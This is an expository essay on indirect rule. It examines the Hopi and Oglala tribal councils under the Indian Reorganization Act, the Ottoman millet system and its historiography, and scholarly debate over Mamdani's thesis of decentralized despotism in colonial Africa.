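La Farge knew that many Hopi opposed a proposal by ignoring it. The constitution passed in October 1936 by 651 votes to 104, but hardly anyone voted in Hotevilla, a village whose founders had left their old home in 1906 after a quarrel over cooperating with the government. The secretary approved the constitution that December. It made real concessions to the villages, which kept control of family disputes and their own farmland. Each village's kikmongwi also had to certify its representatives before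 they could sit on the council.

Some leaders used this rule to keep their villages out, and the council stopped working in the early 1940s. John Boyden, a lawyer from Salt Lake City, helped revive it in the 1950s while pursuing Hopi land claims. The Bureau recognized the council again in 1955, although several villages still sent no representatives. The constitution had given the council the power to prevent leases, and in 1961 Secretary Stewart Udall agreed that it could also grant them.

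In 1966 the Hopi council joined the Navajo in leasing land on Black Mesa to a subsidiary of the Peabody Coal Company. The coal fed power plants that served cities across the Southwest. Peabody mixed part of it with water and sent it through a 273-mile pipeline to Nevada, using more than a billion gallons a year from a desert aquifer. The law professor Charles Wilkinson later found documents showing that Boyden had worked for Peabody while he represented the Hopi.

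Traditional Hopi leaders sued in 1971 to cancel the lease. The federal courts dismissed the case because it could not proceed without the Hopi Tribe as a party, and nobody could sue the tribe without its consent. The council's legal independence therefore protected it from lawsuits by its own people as well as by outsiders.

Peabody and the power companies gained most, because the original royalty was low and the water was cheap. The council also gained. After a 1987 renegotiation raised the royalty, coal revenue paid for most of the tribal government's budget for many years, and the services it funded reached people who had never accepted the council. Even so, the lease is strong evidence against the argument that federal approval protected tribes from bad bargains, because the secretary had to approve it and did.

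### Pine Ridge and Wounded Knee

The Oglala, one of the Lakota or western Sioux peoples, had written constitutions at Pine Ridge before 1934. Many older Oglala thought that a major decision needed the consent of three-quarters of adult men, the share that an 1868 treaty required for giving up land. Voters there accepted the Act by 74 votes, and the secretary of the interior approved a new constitution in January 1936.

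Reinhardt (2000) finds in *A government not of their choosing* that people known as full bloods generally opposed the new system, while those known as mixed bloods generally favored it. These labels referred to language, schooling and way of life as well as ancestry. The council's program in its first decade often went against the interests of the full bloods, but the Bureau kept most of its old authority and weakened much of what the council tried to do.

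Biolsi's *Organizing the Lakota* stresses that the Bureau had designed the new government and still controlled rations, relief jobs and credit at Pine Ridge and neighboring Rosebud. A council with so little to give probably struggled to win support. A study cited in *Tribal Populations in Transition* (1990) found that people at Rosebud of at least half Sioux ancestry believed they had lived better around 1900 than after 1930.

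The conflict became violent under Richard Wilson, tribal president from 1972 to 1976. Opponents accused him of corruption and of using armed supporters against them. Wilson presented himself as a defender of tribal sovereignty. An attempt to impeach him failed in February 1973, while federal marshals guarded the Bureau's offices in the town of Pine Ridge. A few days later, full-blood opponents and members of the American Indian Movement, a national protest organization, occupied the village of Wounded Knee, where soldiers had massacred Lakota people in 1890. They demanded Wilson's removal and a return to the 1868 treaty.

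Federal forces besieged the village for 71 days. Gunfire killed two of the occupiers and paralyzed a marshal. Wilson stayed in office and won reelection in 1974. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found that vote full of irregularities, but neither the Bureau nor the courts overturned the result. Voters removed him in 1976.

Reinhardt's later book, *Ruling Pine Ridge*, describes the change after 1934 as one from direct to indirect colonialism. This fits 1973 well in one respect, because Washington recognized Wilson as tribal president and its marshals stood between him and people who wanted him out, much as a colonial government's constables protected an unpopular chief. But chiefs in most colonies did not have to win elections, and voters eventually removed Wilson even though the elections were badly run. The siege also had causes that did not come from the tribal constitution, including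 poverty and the loss of treaty land.

### Were the councils puppets?

Critics say that the Act imposed a form of government. *The Indian New Deal to Tribal Termination* argues that the new constitutions reflected what Collier thought best for tribes and often clashed with their own institutions. French makes a subtler objection. In his view the Act continued the old policy by other means, because it turned tribes into units that a modern administration could identify and manage. (Mahmood Mamdani has gone further and treated the American reservation as a model for colonial rule elsewhere.)

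Other scholars put more weight on what tribes did with the Act. In *The Nations Within* (1984), Vine Deloria Jr. and Clifford Lytle treated it as a real but limited recovery of self-government. They distinguished self-government, which federal officials were willing to accept, from the nationhood that many Indians wanted. Elmer Rusco, a political scientist who studied the Act's origins, disputed the common claim that the Bureau had imposed one model constitution on every tribe.

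The constitutions contain evidence of both Bureau influence and tribal choice. Haas wrote that many of their provisions were substantially the same, especially those in which tribes claimed the powers in the Act. Tribes are unlikely to have written such similar wording without the Bureau's help. But Haas also found wide variation in membership rules, the form of government and the secretary's role. Some tribes adapted governments they already had, and others gave their chiefs a role alongside an elected council.

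Some councils achieved a lot quickly. The Makah of Washington State, whose council consisted almost entirely of full bloods, bought an abandoned army engineers' camp and moved 64 houses to the village of Neah Bay. The project cost the tribe about $60,000 and gave about 250 people better homes. Elsewhere a few treasurers misused funds, and some council members paid themselves for excessive travel. Haas called these cases exceptional, though he had reason to defend a program his own agency ran.

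"Puppet" describes the councils' early dependence on the Bureau better than what they became. In 1982 the Supreme Court upheld a tax that the Jicarilla Apache of New Mexico had placed on oil and gas companies. The tribe had organized under the Act in 1937, but the court accepted that its power to tax was part of its own sovereignty, much as Margold had argued. That principle mattered more than the tribe's constitution. Three years later the court let the Navajo, who had rejected the Act, tax a mining company without federal approval. The Jicarilla had needed the secretary's approval because their constitution required it.

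Congress was the greatest threat to tribal governments, and the Act did little to protect them from it. In the 1950s the federal government ended its recognition of more than 100 tribes, which then lost their reservations and federal services. In 1954 Congress voted to end recognition of both the Menominee, who had accepted the Act by 596 votes to 15, and the Klamath, who had rejected it by 408 to 56. Congress later restored both tribes, but it can still abolish a tribal council's powers, so even a council freely elected by the tribe's members remains under an outside power.

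Members who have a complaint against their council depend mostly on tribal elections and tribal courts. Julia Martinez of Santa Clara Pueblo sued because the pueblo denied membership to her children, whose father was Navajo, but allowed it for the children of men who married outsiders. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Indian Civil Rights Act did not authorize such a suit against the pueblo in federal court, which gave the pueblo more protection from federal interference.

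### Federal approval in 2026

The federal government still has a role in tribal constitutions, but a narrower one. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 25—Indians*, when a tribe uses the Act's procedure, the secretary of the interior must hold an election within 180 days of the tribe's request for a new constitution, or within 90 days for an amendment. The secretary then has 45 days to approve the result and can refuse only if it conflicts with applicable law. If the secretary doesn't decide by the deadline, the constitution or amendment takes effect. Congress added these limits in 1988. In 2000 it ended the secretary's power to approve a tribe's lawyer, and in 2004 it confirmed that tribes may adopt constitutions through their own procedures.

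These elections are federal, and their turnout rules affect who controls the outcome. In the 1960s the Bureau of Indian Affairs found that low turnout was invalidating many votes, partly because members had moved away. It began to require registration and applied the 30 percent turnout minimum only to registered voters. If a tribe has 4,000 eligible adults and 1,000 register, 300 ballots make the election valid and 151 votes can change the constitution. The bureau later proposed to stop accepting members' petitions as a general way to start a reorganization, so that people would work through their tribal government. That is reasonable if the council is honest, but less so if the council itself is what members need to fix.

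Federal control over land remains stronger. The Indian Reorganization Act still requires the secretary of the interior's approval when an owner transfers restricted land to a tribe, and most mineral leases need federal approval. For many surface leases, a 2012 law lets a tribe approve the lease itself once the secretary has approved its leasing rules. The secretary also issues corporate charters, which a tribe's governing body can now ratify without a popular vote. Chartered tribes can lease trust land for up to 25 years. Charters and trust protection are also open to tribes that voted against the Act in the 1930s.

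Some federal approval powers survive only because tribes' own constitutions contain them. The 1988 reform did not change existing constitutions, so a tribe that promised in 1936 to submit certain laws to Washington must keep doing so until it amends its constitution. Many tribes have made such amendments or are considering them. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Indian Reorganization Act in Minnesota* reports that the state's Ojibwe and Dakota are reshaping the forms of government that federal officials imposed on them.

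## Religious communities under the Ottoman millet system

Unlike tribes with reservations in the United States, the Christian and Jewish communities of the Ottoman Empire had no territory of their own. Their members lived among Muslims and one another, and answered to their own clergy on marriage, worship and much else. Historians call this arrangement the millet system, after the Turkish word *millet*, which could mean a religion or a people.

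Muslims made up about two-thirds of the empire's population and formed its ruling class. The non-Muslim communities ran many of their own affairs, but much of the standard account of how they were governed is wrong for the first three centuries. In that account, which *Burying the Millet System* (Ueno 2025) traces to a 1937 study by Alford Carleton, the sultans governed them indirectly through three religious heads in Istanbul: the Greek Orthodox patriarch, the Armenian patriarch and the chief rabbi.

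### What the communities controlled

Priests and rabbis performed marriages, granted divorces and judged many family disputes by church or Jewish law. Communities also ran schools, hospitals and poor relief, funded mostly by donations, fees and income from property. Ottoman officials rarely took an interest in what a community taught its children.

Ottoman law ranked Muslims above everyone else. Islamic law guaranteed Christians and Jews their lives, property and right to worship in return for submission and a special head tax, the *cizye*. They needed a license to build a new church, could not seek converts among Muslims and had to wear distinctive dress, as Kymlicka (1996) notes in *Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance*. Islamic courts did not accept their testimony against Muslims. A few Orthodox families from Istanbul supplied governors for Wallachia and Moldavia, and wealthy Armenians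 lent money to officials, but most high offices required conversion to Islam. The communities had no vote on the empire's laws or taxes.

### The letter of appointment and its price

A patriarch or bishop needed a *berat*, a letter of appointment from the sultan. The church chose its patriarch and the sultan confirmed him. Kenanoglu (2011), in *Is Millet System a Reality or a Myth?*, quotes the historian Halil İnalcık, who compared the patriarch's position to that of a craft guild's warden, whom the members elected and the sultan approved. In 1695 the patriarch of Peć, head of the Serbian church, complained that he could not collect alms because the new sultan had not renewed his *berat*.

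A new patriarch paid a fee, the *pişkeş*, for his letter of appointment, and then a yearly sum to the treasury. The letter listed the income he could collect, which included alms, church dues and part of the estates of dead clergy. He could not lawfully collect anything else. The treasury settled accounts with him every year, and the patriarchates usually owed it money. Kenanoglu concludes that the clergy were tax farmers, people who paid the government for the right to collect a revenue.

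The fee gave officials a reason to change patriarchs often. The historian Steven Runciman counted 61 changes of Orthodox patriarch between 1595 and 1695, involving only 31 men, so a term lasted about 20 months on average. Rivals borrowed money to outbid each other. The winner recovered the cost from his bishops, who recovered it from their priests and parishioners. Lugard described a similar trade in offices under the emirs of Northern Nigeria.

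The head tax was a separate charge on adult men. From 1691 the poor officially owed one gold coin a year, people of middling wealth two and the rich four. Officials often set a single total for a whole community, whose leaders then decided who paid what. In an invented example, a town has 300 Jewish taxpayers:

(150 × 1) + (120 × 2) + (30 × 4) = 510 gold coins

If 50 of the poor men avoid paying and the total stays the same, the other 250 must together pay 510 coins instead of 460, about 11 percent more each. Leaders had to cover any shortfall themselves, so they had good reason to watch their neighbors. For most city families the tax was annoying rather than ruinous, and in return they were exempt from military service.

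### The myth of 1453

The encyclopedia entry *Millet System* summarizes the traditional story, in which Sultan Mehmed II created the system after he conquered Constantinople in 1453. He supposedly gave the patriarch Gennadios Scholarios authority over all the empire's Orthodox Christians and made similar grants to an Armenian bishop and a rabbi.

In *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (1982), Braude called this a foundation myth. He argued that early Ottoman documents did not use *millet* as a term for the sultan's Christian and Jewish subjects, and that a patriarch's letter gave powers to him personally rather than to a permanent institution. As Orthodox History's *The Donation of Mehmet* summarizes his argument, historians had projected a much later arrangement back onto the fifteenth century. The communities had reason to believe the story, because an ancient grant from the conqueror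 helped them defend their privileges against officials who wanted to reduce them.

Government and local records show that arrangements varied between and within religious communities. The Orthodox patriarchs of Antioch, Jerusalem and Alexandria had their own letters of appointment, as did the heads of the churches of Peć, Ohrid and Cyprus. Jews belonged to separate congregations, often named after the places their ancestors had left, and the government had no comparable arrangement with a chief rabbi until the 1830s.

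Kenanoglu agrees that there was no millet system, but rejects Braude's evidence about the word *millet* because he found early documents that use it for Christians. He is right about the word, but clerks used it only occasionally, in the general sense of "people". The letters that defined the Istanbul patriarchs' authority in the eighteenth century used another word, *taife* (group). The early uses of *millet* therefore do not support the traditional account of a millet system.

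The Orthodox and Armenian patriarchs in Istanbul became much more powerful in the eighteenth century, at the expense of other church leaders. Ueno (2023), in *Cooperation with the Empire*, finds that money mattered less to the Armenian patriarch's rise than to the Orthodox patriarch's. Around 1700 the government turned against Catholic missionaries, and it needed the Armenian patriarch's help to stop Armenians from converting. Armenians who opposed Catholicism used this need to win more rights for his office.

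The Greek revolt of 1821 made the government still more dependent on clergy, even though the government executed the Orthodox patriarch that year. *Purifying Istanbul* (Ueno 2025) describes how officials tried to find rebels among the capital's Christians. They told the new patriarch to have the members of each guild vouch for one another, but the carpenters, butchers and tavern keepers never came to do so. Later in 1821 the government began requiring a pass for travel to or from Istanbul. Islamic judges issued the passes but did not know the Christians who applied, so from 1824 Christians had to bring a certificate of identity from their patriarchate.

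Colonial governments relied on chiefs for much the same reason. Over the next fifteen years the Ottoman government also recognized representatives for smaller groups, including Jews and several kinds of Catholics. A security crisis in the 1820s did much to create the uniform system that scholars dated to 1453.

### Going to the Islamic judge

Christians and Jews could take family matters to their own clergy or to the *kadi*, the judge of the local Islamic court. The dissertation *Legal Plurality in Family Law* compares the registers of both kinds of court in Istanbul in the late seventeenth century. Kenanoglu argues that the clergy had no real courts. Their letters allowed them to reconcile two parties "with their consent", which he reads as a power to arbitrate. His claim is too strong, since the patriarchate's court kept its own registers. But he is probably right that clergy had trouble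 enforcing a judgment on anyone willing to go elsewhere.

Many Christians and Jews were willing to take their disputes to Islamic courts. In one set of court records, cases within a non-Muslim community outnumbered cases between communities by about two to one. Women had particular reasons to use these courts. The Orthodox Church allowed divorce only on limited grounds, while a kadi, or Islamic judge, could register a divorce that both spouses had agreed on, usually in return for the wife giving up money her husband owed her. Jewish law gave a daughter no share of her father's estate if she had brothers. Under Islamic law, a daughter with one brother and no other heirs received a third, which gave her a reason to prefer the kadi and her brother an equally good reason to prefer the rabbi.

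Men also went to the kadi to avoid church rules, for example to divorce or remarry. Kermeli (2013) attributes the cases of Christian couples in Crete to poverty, forced conversion and second marriages. Couples of different religions also needed the court. Gara writes that society expected people to marry within their own community, but that a Muslim man and a Christian woman could register a contract before a kadi.

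Clergy responded with excommunication and could refuse church burials. They also asked the government to stop kadis from marrying Christians without the church's permission. But kadis collected fees for registering marriages, so they had little reason to turn couples away.

The Islamic court was less useful to non-Muslims against a Muslim opponent. Kuran and Lustig (2012) found that its rules were biased against non-Muslims, yet non-Muslims did fairly well in the mixed cases that reached judgment. This was because they expected bias and settled most disputes out of court, so the cases that remained were unusually strong. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of fair judges. This bias did not arise in disputes between two Christians, so the court protected Christians better against their own bishop than against a Muslim neighbor. Many African women under colonial rule, by contrast,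 faced chiefs and officials who enforced much the same version of custom.

### The edicts of 1839 and 1856

In 1839 the sultan promised all his subjects, whatever their religion, security of life, honor and property, along with regular taxes and public trials. His edict of 1856, translated in World History Commons' *An Ottoman “Bill of Rights”*, went further. It opened government jobs and state schools to people of every religion and promised equality in taxation and military service. The head tax ended, but most non-Muslims then paid a new tax to stay out of the army, so many of them noticed little change.

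The 1856 edict confirmed the communities' privileges but also required them to reform. Clergy were to receive fixed salaries instead of collecting dues, and assemblies of clergy and laymen were to manage each community's secular business. European governments had pressed for the edict after fighting on the sultan's side in the Crimean War. According to *Modernizing the Millet*, reformers within the state and among Christian and Jewish elites also wanted change, as did Italian Jews who petitioned in 1861 to leave the main Jewish community.

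### The Armenian constitution

Since well before 1856, Armenians in Istanbul had been arguing over who should control the patriarchate. A small group of rich bankers and officials had long dominated it, while the guilds paid much of its costs and wanted a say in running it. In March 1857 the patriarch invited more than 300 delegates to discuss a draft constitution. Young men who had studied in Paris did much of the later drafting. The community adopted a constitution in 1860, the government suspended it the following year, and a shorter version became law in 1863.

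The constitution created a general assembly with 140 seats:

| Who elected the members | Seats |
|---|---|
| Clergy in Istanbul | 20 |
| Lay voters in Istanbul | 80 |
| Armenians in the provinces | 40 |

The assembly elected the patriarch, but the sultan still had to confirm him. The assembly could also accuse the patriarch of breaking the constitution. It elected a religious council of 14 clergymen and a civil council of 20 laymen. The religious council kept control of doctrine and ordination. Separate bodies under the civil council managed schools, finances and property.

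Previously, a wife with a complaint against her husband would have depended on a bishop or his deputy. Now her case could go to a judicial council of four clergymen and four laymen. Laymen also decided what the schools taught and checked how the patriarchate spent its money. But women could not vote, and men could vote only if they paid a minimum community tax or qualified through their profession.

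The distribution of seats was also very unequal. About a tenth of the empire's Armenians lived in Istanbul, and they elected 100 members. If the other nine-tenths elected 40, then, relative to population:

(100 ÷ 10) ÷ (40 ÷ 90) = 22.5

An Armenian in Istanbul had more than twenty times the representation of one in the provinces. Mkrtich Khrimian, a patriarch from the eastern city of Van, tried to give the provinces more weight but resigned in 1873 after resistance in the capital. In 1872 the assembly had sent the government a report on illegal taxes, violence and land seizures in the east, but the government did little in response. The constitution gave Armenians power over their own clergy but none over the governors and armed landlords who threatened villagers.

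Other communities made similar changes. The Orthodox patriarchate got a mixed council of eight laymen and four bishops, though its bishops kept more power than the Armenian clergy did. The Jewish regulations of 1865 set up an assembly of 60 laymen and 20 rabbis.

### Peace between groups and freedom within them

The sociologist Karen Barkey attributes the system to bargaining. *The Ottoman Millet System* (Barkey and Gavrilis 2016) describes ad hoc negotiations between the state and the heads of communities it did not want to assimilate. In *Outline for a Discussion on Toleration* (2015), Barkey defines toleration as more or less the absence of persecution, so people can be tolerated without being accepted as full members of society.

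The early sultans had practical reasons for restraint, because Christians far outnumbered Muslims in the Balkans. They also had a model in older Islamic agreements that protected Christians and Jews in return for a tax. Barkey thinks some rulers went further and valued diversity for its own sake. She cites a German traveler's story about Süleyman the Magnificent. Asked whether he should exterminate the Jews, the sultan pointed to a vase of flowers and said that each color added to the beauty of the others. He then said that each nation contributed to his wealth and reputation. The story may not be true, but the remark about what each nation contributed fits the fiscal records well.

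The same state persecuted Shiite Muslims, whom it suspected of siding with its rival Iran. Barkey cites this persecution to stress that toleration was a policy toward particular groups and that rulers could withdraw it.

Kymlicka, a political philosopher, accepts that the arrangement kept peace between religions but objects that it did not make their members free. He calls it "a federation of theocracies". Each community could punish its own heretics, and leaving Islam was a crime. He argues that people have a basic interest in being able to judge whether their inherited way of life is worth keeping, and that this requires free speech, education and the right to leave their religion. In his view, a system that protects only groups denies people these things, even if nobody forces them to convert.

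Kymlicka attributes to the philosopher Michael Sandel the reply that some commitments define who a person is, so it makes no sense to ask people to stand apart from them. A devout Armenian might not have seen the church as something she had chosen or could reject. But this does not justify punishing someone who did want to leave. Kymlicka accepts that group self-government can be compatible with freedom if the community respects its members' civil rights. He compares the Ottoman communities with American Indian tribes, citing a report that the Pueblo denied housing benefits to members who became Protestants.

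Kymlicka's historical account is weaker than his philosophical argument. He dates the three communities to 1456 and treats them as one stable system that lasted nearly five centuries, but Braude's work makes this account hard to accept. In the early centuries, many clergy were too weak to run a theocracy, and an unhappy spouse could go to the kadi (an Islamic judge).

The treatment of Armenian Catholics supports him, however. Thousands of Armenians had become Catholics despite their clergy's opposition, and many worshipped in secret. In 1828, after a British, French and Russian fleet destroyed the Ottoman navy at Navarino, the government expelled thousands of these converts from Istanbul. Ueno shows that the Armenian clergy cooperated, partly to get rid of Catholics and partly to prove their own loyalty. Converts could not worship openly until 1830, when France pressed the government to recognize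 a separate Catholic community, although people had long been able to choose between courts for a divorce.

Barkey explains why the empire's religious communities lived together for so long with relatively little violence, while Kymlicka asks whether their members were free. These are mostly different questions, and the Ottoman record supports much of both arguments.

### Nationalism, foreign patrons and the genocide of 1915

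The system depended on people treating religion as their main public identity. This became harder to maintain in the nineteenth century, especially in the Orthodox Church, where Greek bishops governed Bulgarians, Serbs and Arabs. Bulgarians demanded their own church, and the sultan created one in 1870. Other districts could join it if two-thirds of their Orthodox inhabitants agreed. Choosing a church became a way of declaring a nationality, and in Macedonia rival armed bands later forced villages to choose.

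Foreign governments also offered to protect particular communities. Russia claimed to speak for the Orthodox, France for Catholics and, later, Britain for Protestants. Protection helped some merchants and converts. But Ueno finds that from the middle of the century Ottoman officials increasingly saw clergy as a threat, because clergy could give foreign powers an excuse to intervene.

Armenians faced suspicion but received little protection. After Russia defeated the empire in 1878, the Treaty of Berlin required the sultan to carry out reforms in the Armenian provinces and let the European powers supervise them, but the powers did little to enforce it. Some Armenians formed revolutionary parties, and massacres between 1894 and 1896 probably killed more than 100,000 people.

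By 1914 the empire had lost nearly all its land in Europe, and hundreds of thousands of Muslim refugees had arrived with stories of Christian violence. The Committee of Union and Progress, the nationalist party in power, took the empire into the First World War against Russia. Some Armenians fought on the Russian side, and the government treated all Armenians as disloyal. On April 24, 1915, it began arresting Armenian leaders in Istanbul. Officials then deported Armenians from most of Anatolia. Soldiers, irregular fighters and local people killed enormous numbers of them, and others died of hunger and disease on the way to the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million.

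The patriarch could only appeal to ministers to stop them. In 1916 the government abolished the Armenian constitution and moved the patriarchate to Jerusalem. A family code of 1917 took marriage and divorce cases away from the clergy of every community, though the government repealed it two years later.

Barkey attributes the collapse to changes in the world economy and to modern ideas that upset an older balance. These changes explain why the old hierarchy became unstable, but they are too broad to explain genocide. They also affected Ottoman Jews, whom the government did not set out to destroy. Armenians lived along the Russian border, on land the government feared losing, and the men in power chose to remove them during a war.

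### How it differed from colonial rule

The sultan approved patriarchs and could dismiss them, as a colonial governor could with chiefs. But an Orthodox family that moved from Salonica to Izmir kept its church membership and family law, whereas a family that moved within British Africa usually came under another chief.

Ottoman officials also had less opportunity to invent custom than a magistrate in Natal, who could tell a chief what Zulu custom was. Christians and Jews had written laws much older than the empire, and clergy who could read them. A kadi could offer a different rule, but he could not easily tell a rabbi what Jewish law was.

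The line between rulers and subjects was easier to cross than in colonial Africa, though in only one direction. A Christian who converted to Islam could join the Ottoman ruling group, and some converts became grand viziers, whereas an African who converted to Christianity remained a colonial subject. The Ottoman government also promised equality to non-Muslims while still governing them through their clergy, and the parliament that met in 1877 included Christian and Jewish deputies. France, by comparison, did not extend citizenship to all its African subjects until 1946.

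## Mamdani's thesis of decentralized despotism and its critics

The Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani published *Citizen and Subject* in 1996 and reissued it with a new preface in 2018. In the early 1990s, many African governments had given in to demands, mainly from the urban middle class, for multiparty elections. Mamdani asked why these reforms did so little for villagers, and he traced the problem to how colonial governments had ruled the countryside. In *Democracy and the Colonial Heritage in Africa*, a review article from around 1999, the historian Bill Freund notes that others had described rule through chiefs long before, but he credits Mamdani with applying that history to present-day politics.

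### The argument in six steps

1. Colonial states governed two kinds of people in two ways. Europeans, mostly in the towns, were citizens with civil law and political rights. Rural Africans were subjects, whom native authorities ruled by custom. Mamdani calls this the "bifurcated state". Africans in the towns fell in between, since they largely escaped customary law but not racial laws.

2. The chief held every kind of local power. He made rules, enforced them, judged offenders and punished them.

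3. The state decided what custom was. Officials assumed that every African society had a king, chiefs and patriarchs, so they enforced the authoritarian parts of tradition and discarded the parts that had restrained rulers.

4. The state ruled through tribes. Each subject belonged to one, and it determined whose law applied to him and where he could claim land.

5. Resistance divided along the same lines. Townspeople fought racial exclusion, while villagers fought particular chiefs, usually as members of one ethnic group.

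6. Independence ended racial privilege in the towns but left villagers under the same kind of local authority.

Mamdani calls indirect rule decentralized despotism because each chief gave orders, policed them and tried offenders in his own area, with the colonial state behind him. For example, a chief might order every household to dig terraces against erosion. His police would report a man who had not done it, the chief would try him, and the fine would go into the treasury that paid the chief. The man could appeal to the district officer, who may have asked for the terraces in the first place. If the man moved away, he would become a stranger under another chief's law.

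### Apartheid as the typical colonial state

Mamdani treats French rule, British rule and apartheid as versions of the same despotism. Many writers have described French rule as direct, British rule as indirect and apartheid as an exception. Direct rule put everyone under one legal order but denied Africans the rights it granted because of their race. Indirect rule divided Africans into tribes, each under its own authority. In his account, Britain adopted indirect rule first, followed by France and then South Africa.

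Mamdani calls apartheid the generic form of the colonial state in Africa because South Africa did openly and thoroughly what other colonies did less consistently. Apartheid put Africans under chiefs in ethnic homelands, while whites kept parliament and the civil courts.

Freund objects that the most important part of apartheid happened in the cities. Industry needed a stable black workforce, so the government built enormous townships and controlled their residents through officials and fingerprint records rather than chiefs. A possible reply is that Mamdani himself describes apartheid's urban policy as an assault on the few rights that Africans in towns still had. On this view, the government was trying to turn them back into subjects.

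Mamdani's comparison of apartheid with indirect rule elsewhere in Africa works well for South Africa's rural homelands, but calling apartheid typical of colonial rule goes too far, because few other African colonies had a large white electorate or an industrial economy.

### Independence without rural democracy

African governments opened the civil service, the courts and the better neighborhoods to Africans. In the countryside, Mamdani argues, conservative governments kept the chiefs, while radical ones, such as Tanzania's, replaced them with officials who ordered villagers about in the name of development. In both cases villagers could vote for a distant parliament and still have no say over the person who controlled their daily lives. Freund adds that presidents such as Daniel arap Moi of Kenya and Paul Biya of Cameroon successfully used their networks of rural supporters against urban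 reformers.

In Uganda, by contrast, the rebels who later took power replaced chiefs with elected village councils in the areas they held during a guerrilla war in the early 1980s. Mamdani, who chaired an official inquiry into local government after the war, recalls in the 2018 preface that an elder asked him, "Can there be a society without chiefs?"

The historian Frederick Cooper, in *Colonialism in Question* (2005), accuses Mamdani of "leapfrogging" from the policies of the 1920s and 1930s to the politics of the 1980s and 1990s. Mamdani's account leaves out the unions and nationalist movements of the 1940s and 1950s, which won real concessions, and much of what independent governments did later. Freund agrees that too much has happened since the colonial period.

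Mamdani can answer that in some places the link to colonial rule is unbroken. Sierra Leone's law still limits the office of paramount chief to families that held it at independence. Where governments abolished chieftaincy or took away most of the chiefs' powers, however, a harsh local official in 1990 is weak evidence of a colonial legacy. Mamdani would need to show that the official's powers came from the chief's.

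### Weak states and strong chiefs

Sara Berry's 1992 article "Hegemony on a Shoestring" argues that British officials wanted to govern by custom but had too little money and staff to establish what it was. Their inquiries encouraged people to offer rival versions, so custom stayed open to dispute, and people protected their land by winning allies. Cooper likewise describes colonial power as strong in a few places and weak elsewhere.

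Freund cites two later examples. William Munro's study of rural Zimbabwe describes the state's repeated failed attempts to establish its authority. In Kenya, the most successful farmers undermined a program of the 1950s and 1960s to create a consistent system of land ownership.

A weak central government does not rule out local despots, though. A colony with one officer for tens of thousands of people could not watch its chiefs closely, which left them free to extort. Berry's argument does more damage to the claim that the state fixed custom. It also suggests that a government with few soldiers could not protect an unpopular chief indefinitely, as officials in southeastern Nigeria found in 1929. (Freund writes that the warrant chiefs won a remarkable amount of legitimacy fairly quickly, which is hard to square with the women's attacks on them.)

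Bolt and colleagues' figures for British Africa around 1950 provide a direct test of whether one man held all local power. Chiefs who governed without a legally recognized council were rare and concentrated in a few places. The table groups the local treasury areas by their form of government before colonization.

| Government before colonization | Share of treasury areas | Share under a chief alone around 1950 |
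|---|---|---|
| State whose ruler had few checks on him | 7% | 89% |
| State whose ruler depended on a council | 13% | 15% |
| No state | 80% | 11% |

Most of the states in the top row were emirates of the Sokoto Caliphate. Britain mostly kept the autocrats it found, and by 1950 there were few new ones elsewhere. Areas whose chiefs had no councils also spent more of their budgets on administration, mainly salaries, at about 39 percent compared with 18 percent elsewhere. The gap shrinks from 21 to 12 percentage points when areas are compared only within the same colony.

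These figures probably understate the power of individual chiefs. They leave out Southern Rhodesia, Sierra Leone and South Africa, which is central to Mamdani's argument. In Kenya, many local headmen had legal powers of their own and might have controlled everything except the budget. The study still counts most of their districts as governed only by councils because a council ran the treasury.

Later versions of the study also changed its explanation of the councils. Bolt, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Councils and Indirect Rule in British Africa*, say that many of them came from reforms that replaced ineffective agents the British had installed. The 2025 version adds that Africans had pressed officials to create or restore the councils. Mamdani's picture of the chief may therefore fit the early decades of British rule much better than it fits 1950.

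### Towns in West Africa

The split between town and country looks clearest in the settler colonies of southern and eastern Africa, where Europeans founded most of the cities. Many West African towns were much older, and Freund points out that merchant families on the coast had long dealt with both European and African authorities. The words "citizen" and "subject" come from French colonial law, but even in French West Africa politicians could easily cross the boundary between the two. Léopold Senghor, later Senegal's first president, rose to power by connecting the coastal towns, where many Africans had been citizens for decades, with Muslim brotherhoods in the countryside.

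Northern Nigeria is even harder to fit into Mamdani's thesis. Kano was a large city long before the British arrived, and they left it under its emir and his Islamic judges. Most of its people were urban subjects, a group Mamdani's scheme barely covers.

Mamdani's best reply is that the division was legal rather than geographic. A merchant in Lagos could use courts that applied English law, while a merchant in Kano normally went to the emir's judges. With this correction, his account of a two-part state still holds, but his claim about resistance is less convincing, because if the legal boundary did not follow the edge of the town, there is less reason to expect townspeople and villagers to rebel separately.

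### Class and migrant labor

Bridget O'Laughlin criticized Mamdani's thesis in a 2000 article on Mozambique, where Portuguese law separated citizens from "natives" until 1961. She argued that this legal division did not split the country into two societies. Forced labor and migration tied villages to plantations, ports and South African mines, and families often depended on both farming and wages. Giving villagers control over their chiefs would not change the terms on which they had to sell their labor.

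Some of Mamdani's old friends similarly complained that the book had abandoned political economy. He had taught at the University of Dar es Salaam in Tanzania during the 1970s, when scholars there were debating class, imperialism and socialism. In the 2018 preface he recalls that some of them felt "a sense of betrayal." He replied that he had given up the usual language of political economy but not the subject.

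*The Making of the Essential Mamdani*, a reassessment that the African research council CODESRIA published thirty years after the book, largely accepts this defense. It argues that the new vocabulary won the book readers around the world but hid the African debates behind it. For example, the anthropologist Archie Mafeje had argued in 1971 that "tribe" was a product of colonial rule, not a neutral description. The essay is useful for tracing the origins of Mamdani's questions, but it does not test his conclusions.

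Mamdani's defense is only partly convincing. He does write about migrant workers, and one of his main cases is the conflict in South Africa between township residents and rural migrants living in hostels. During the 1976 uprising, the state turned migrant workers against protesting school pupils. Freund says this is just what Mamdani's argument predicts, but adds that the tactic had stopped working by the mid-1980s.

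The bigger problem with Mamdani's thesis is that a chief's legal powers do not explain how he used them. In the Belgian Congo, chiefs forced people to work in the cotton fields because the chiefs earned a premium on every kilogram. A chief with the same powers and a fixed salary would have had less reason to do so. An account of colonial chiefs therefore has to include who wanted labor or crops and what they paid chiefs to supply them.

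### Why many chiefs are popular

The political scientist Carolyn Logan used surveys by Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people across Africa, to show that traditional leaders are among the continent's most trusted public figures. She also found that people who support them are no less likely to support democracy. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the view that chiefs are despots. Logan's explanations for chiefs' support include their closeness to their communities, their responsiveness, their effectiveness and what they symbolize.

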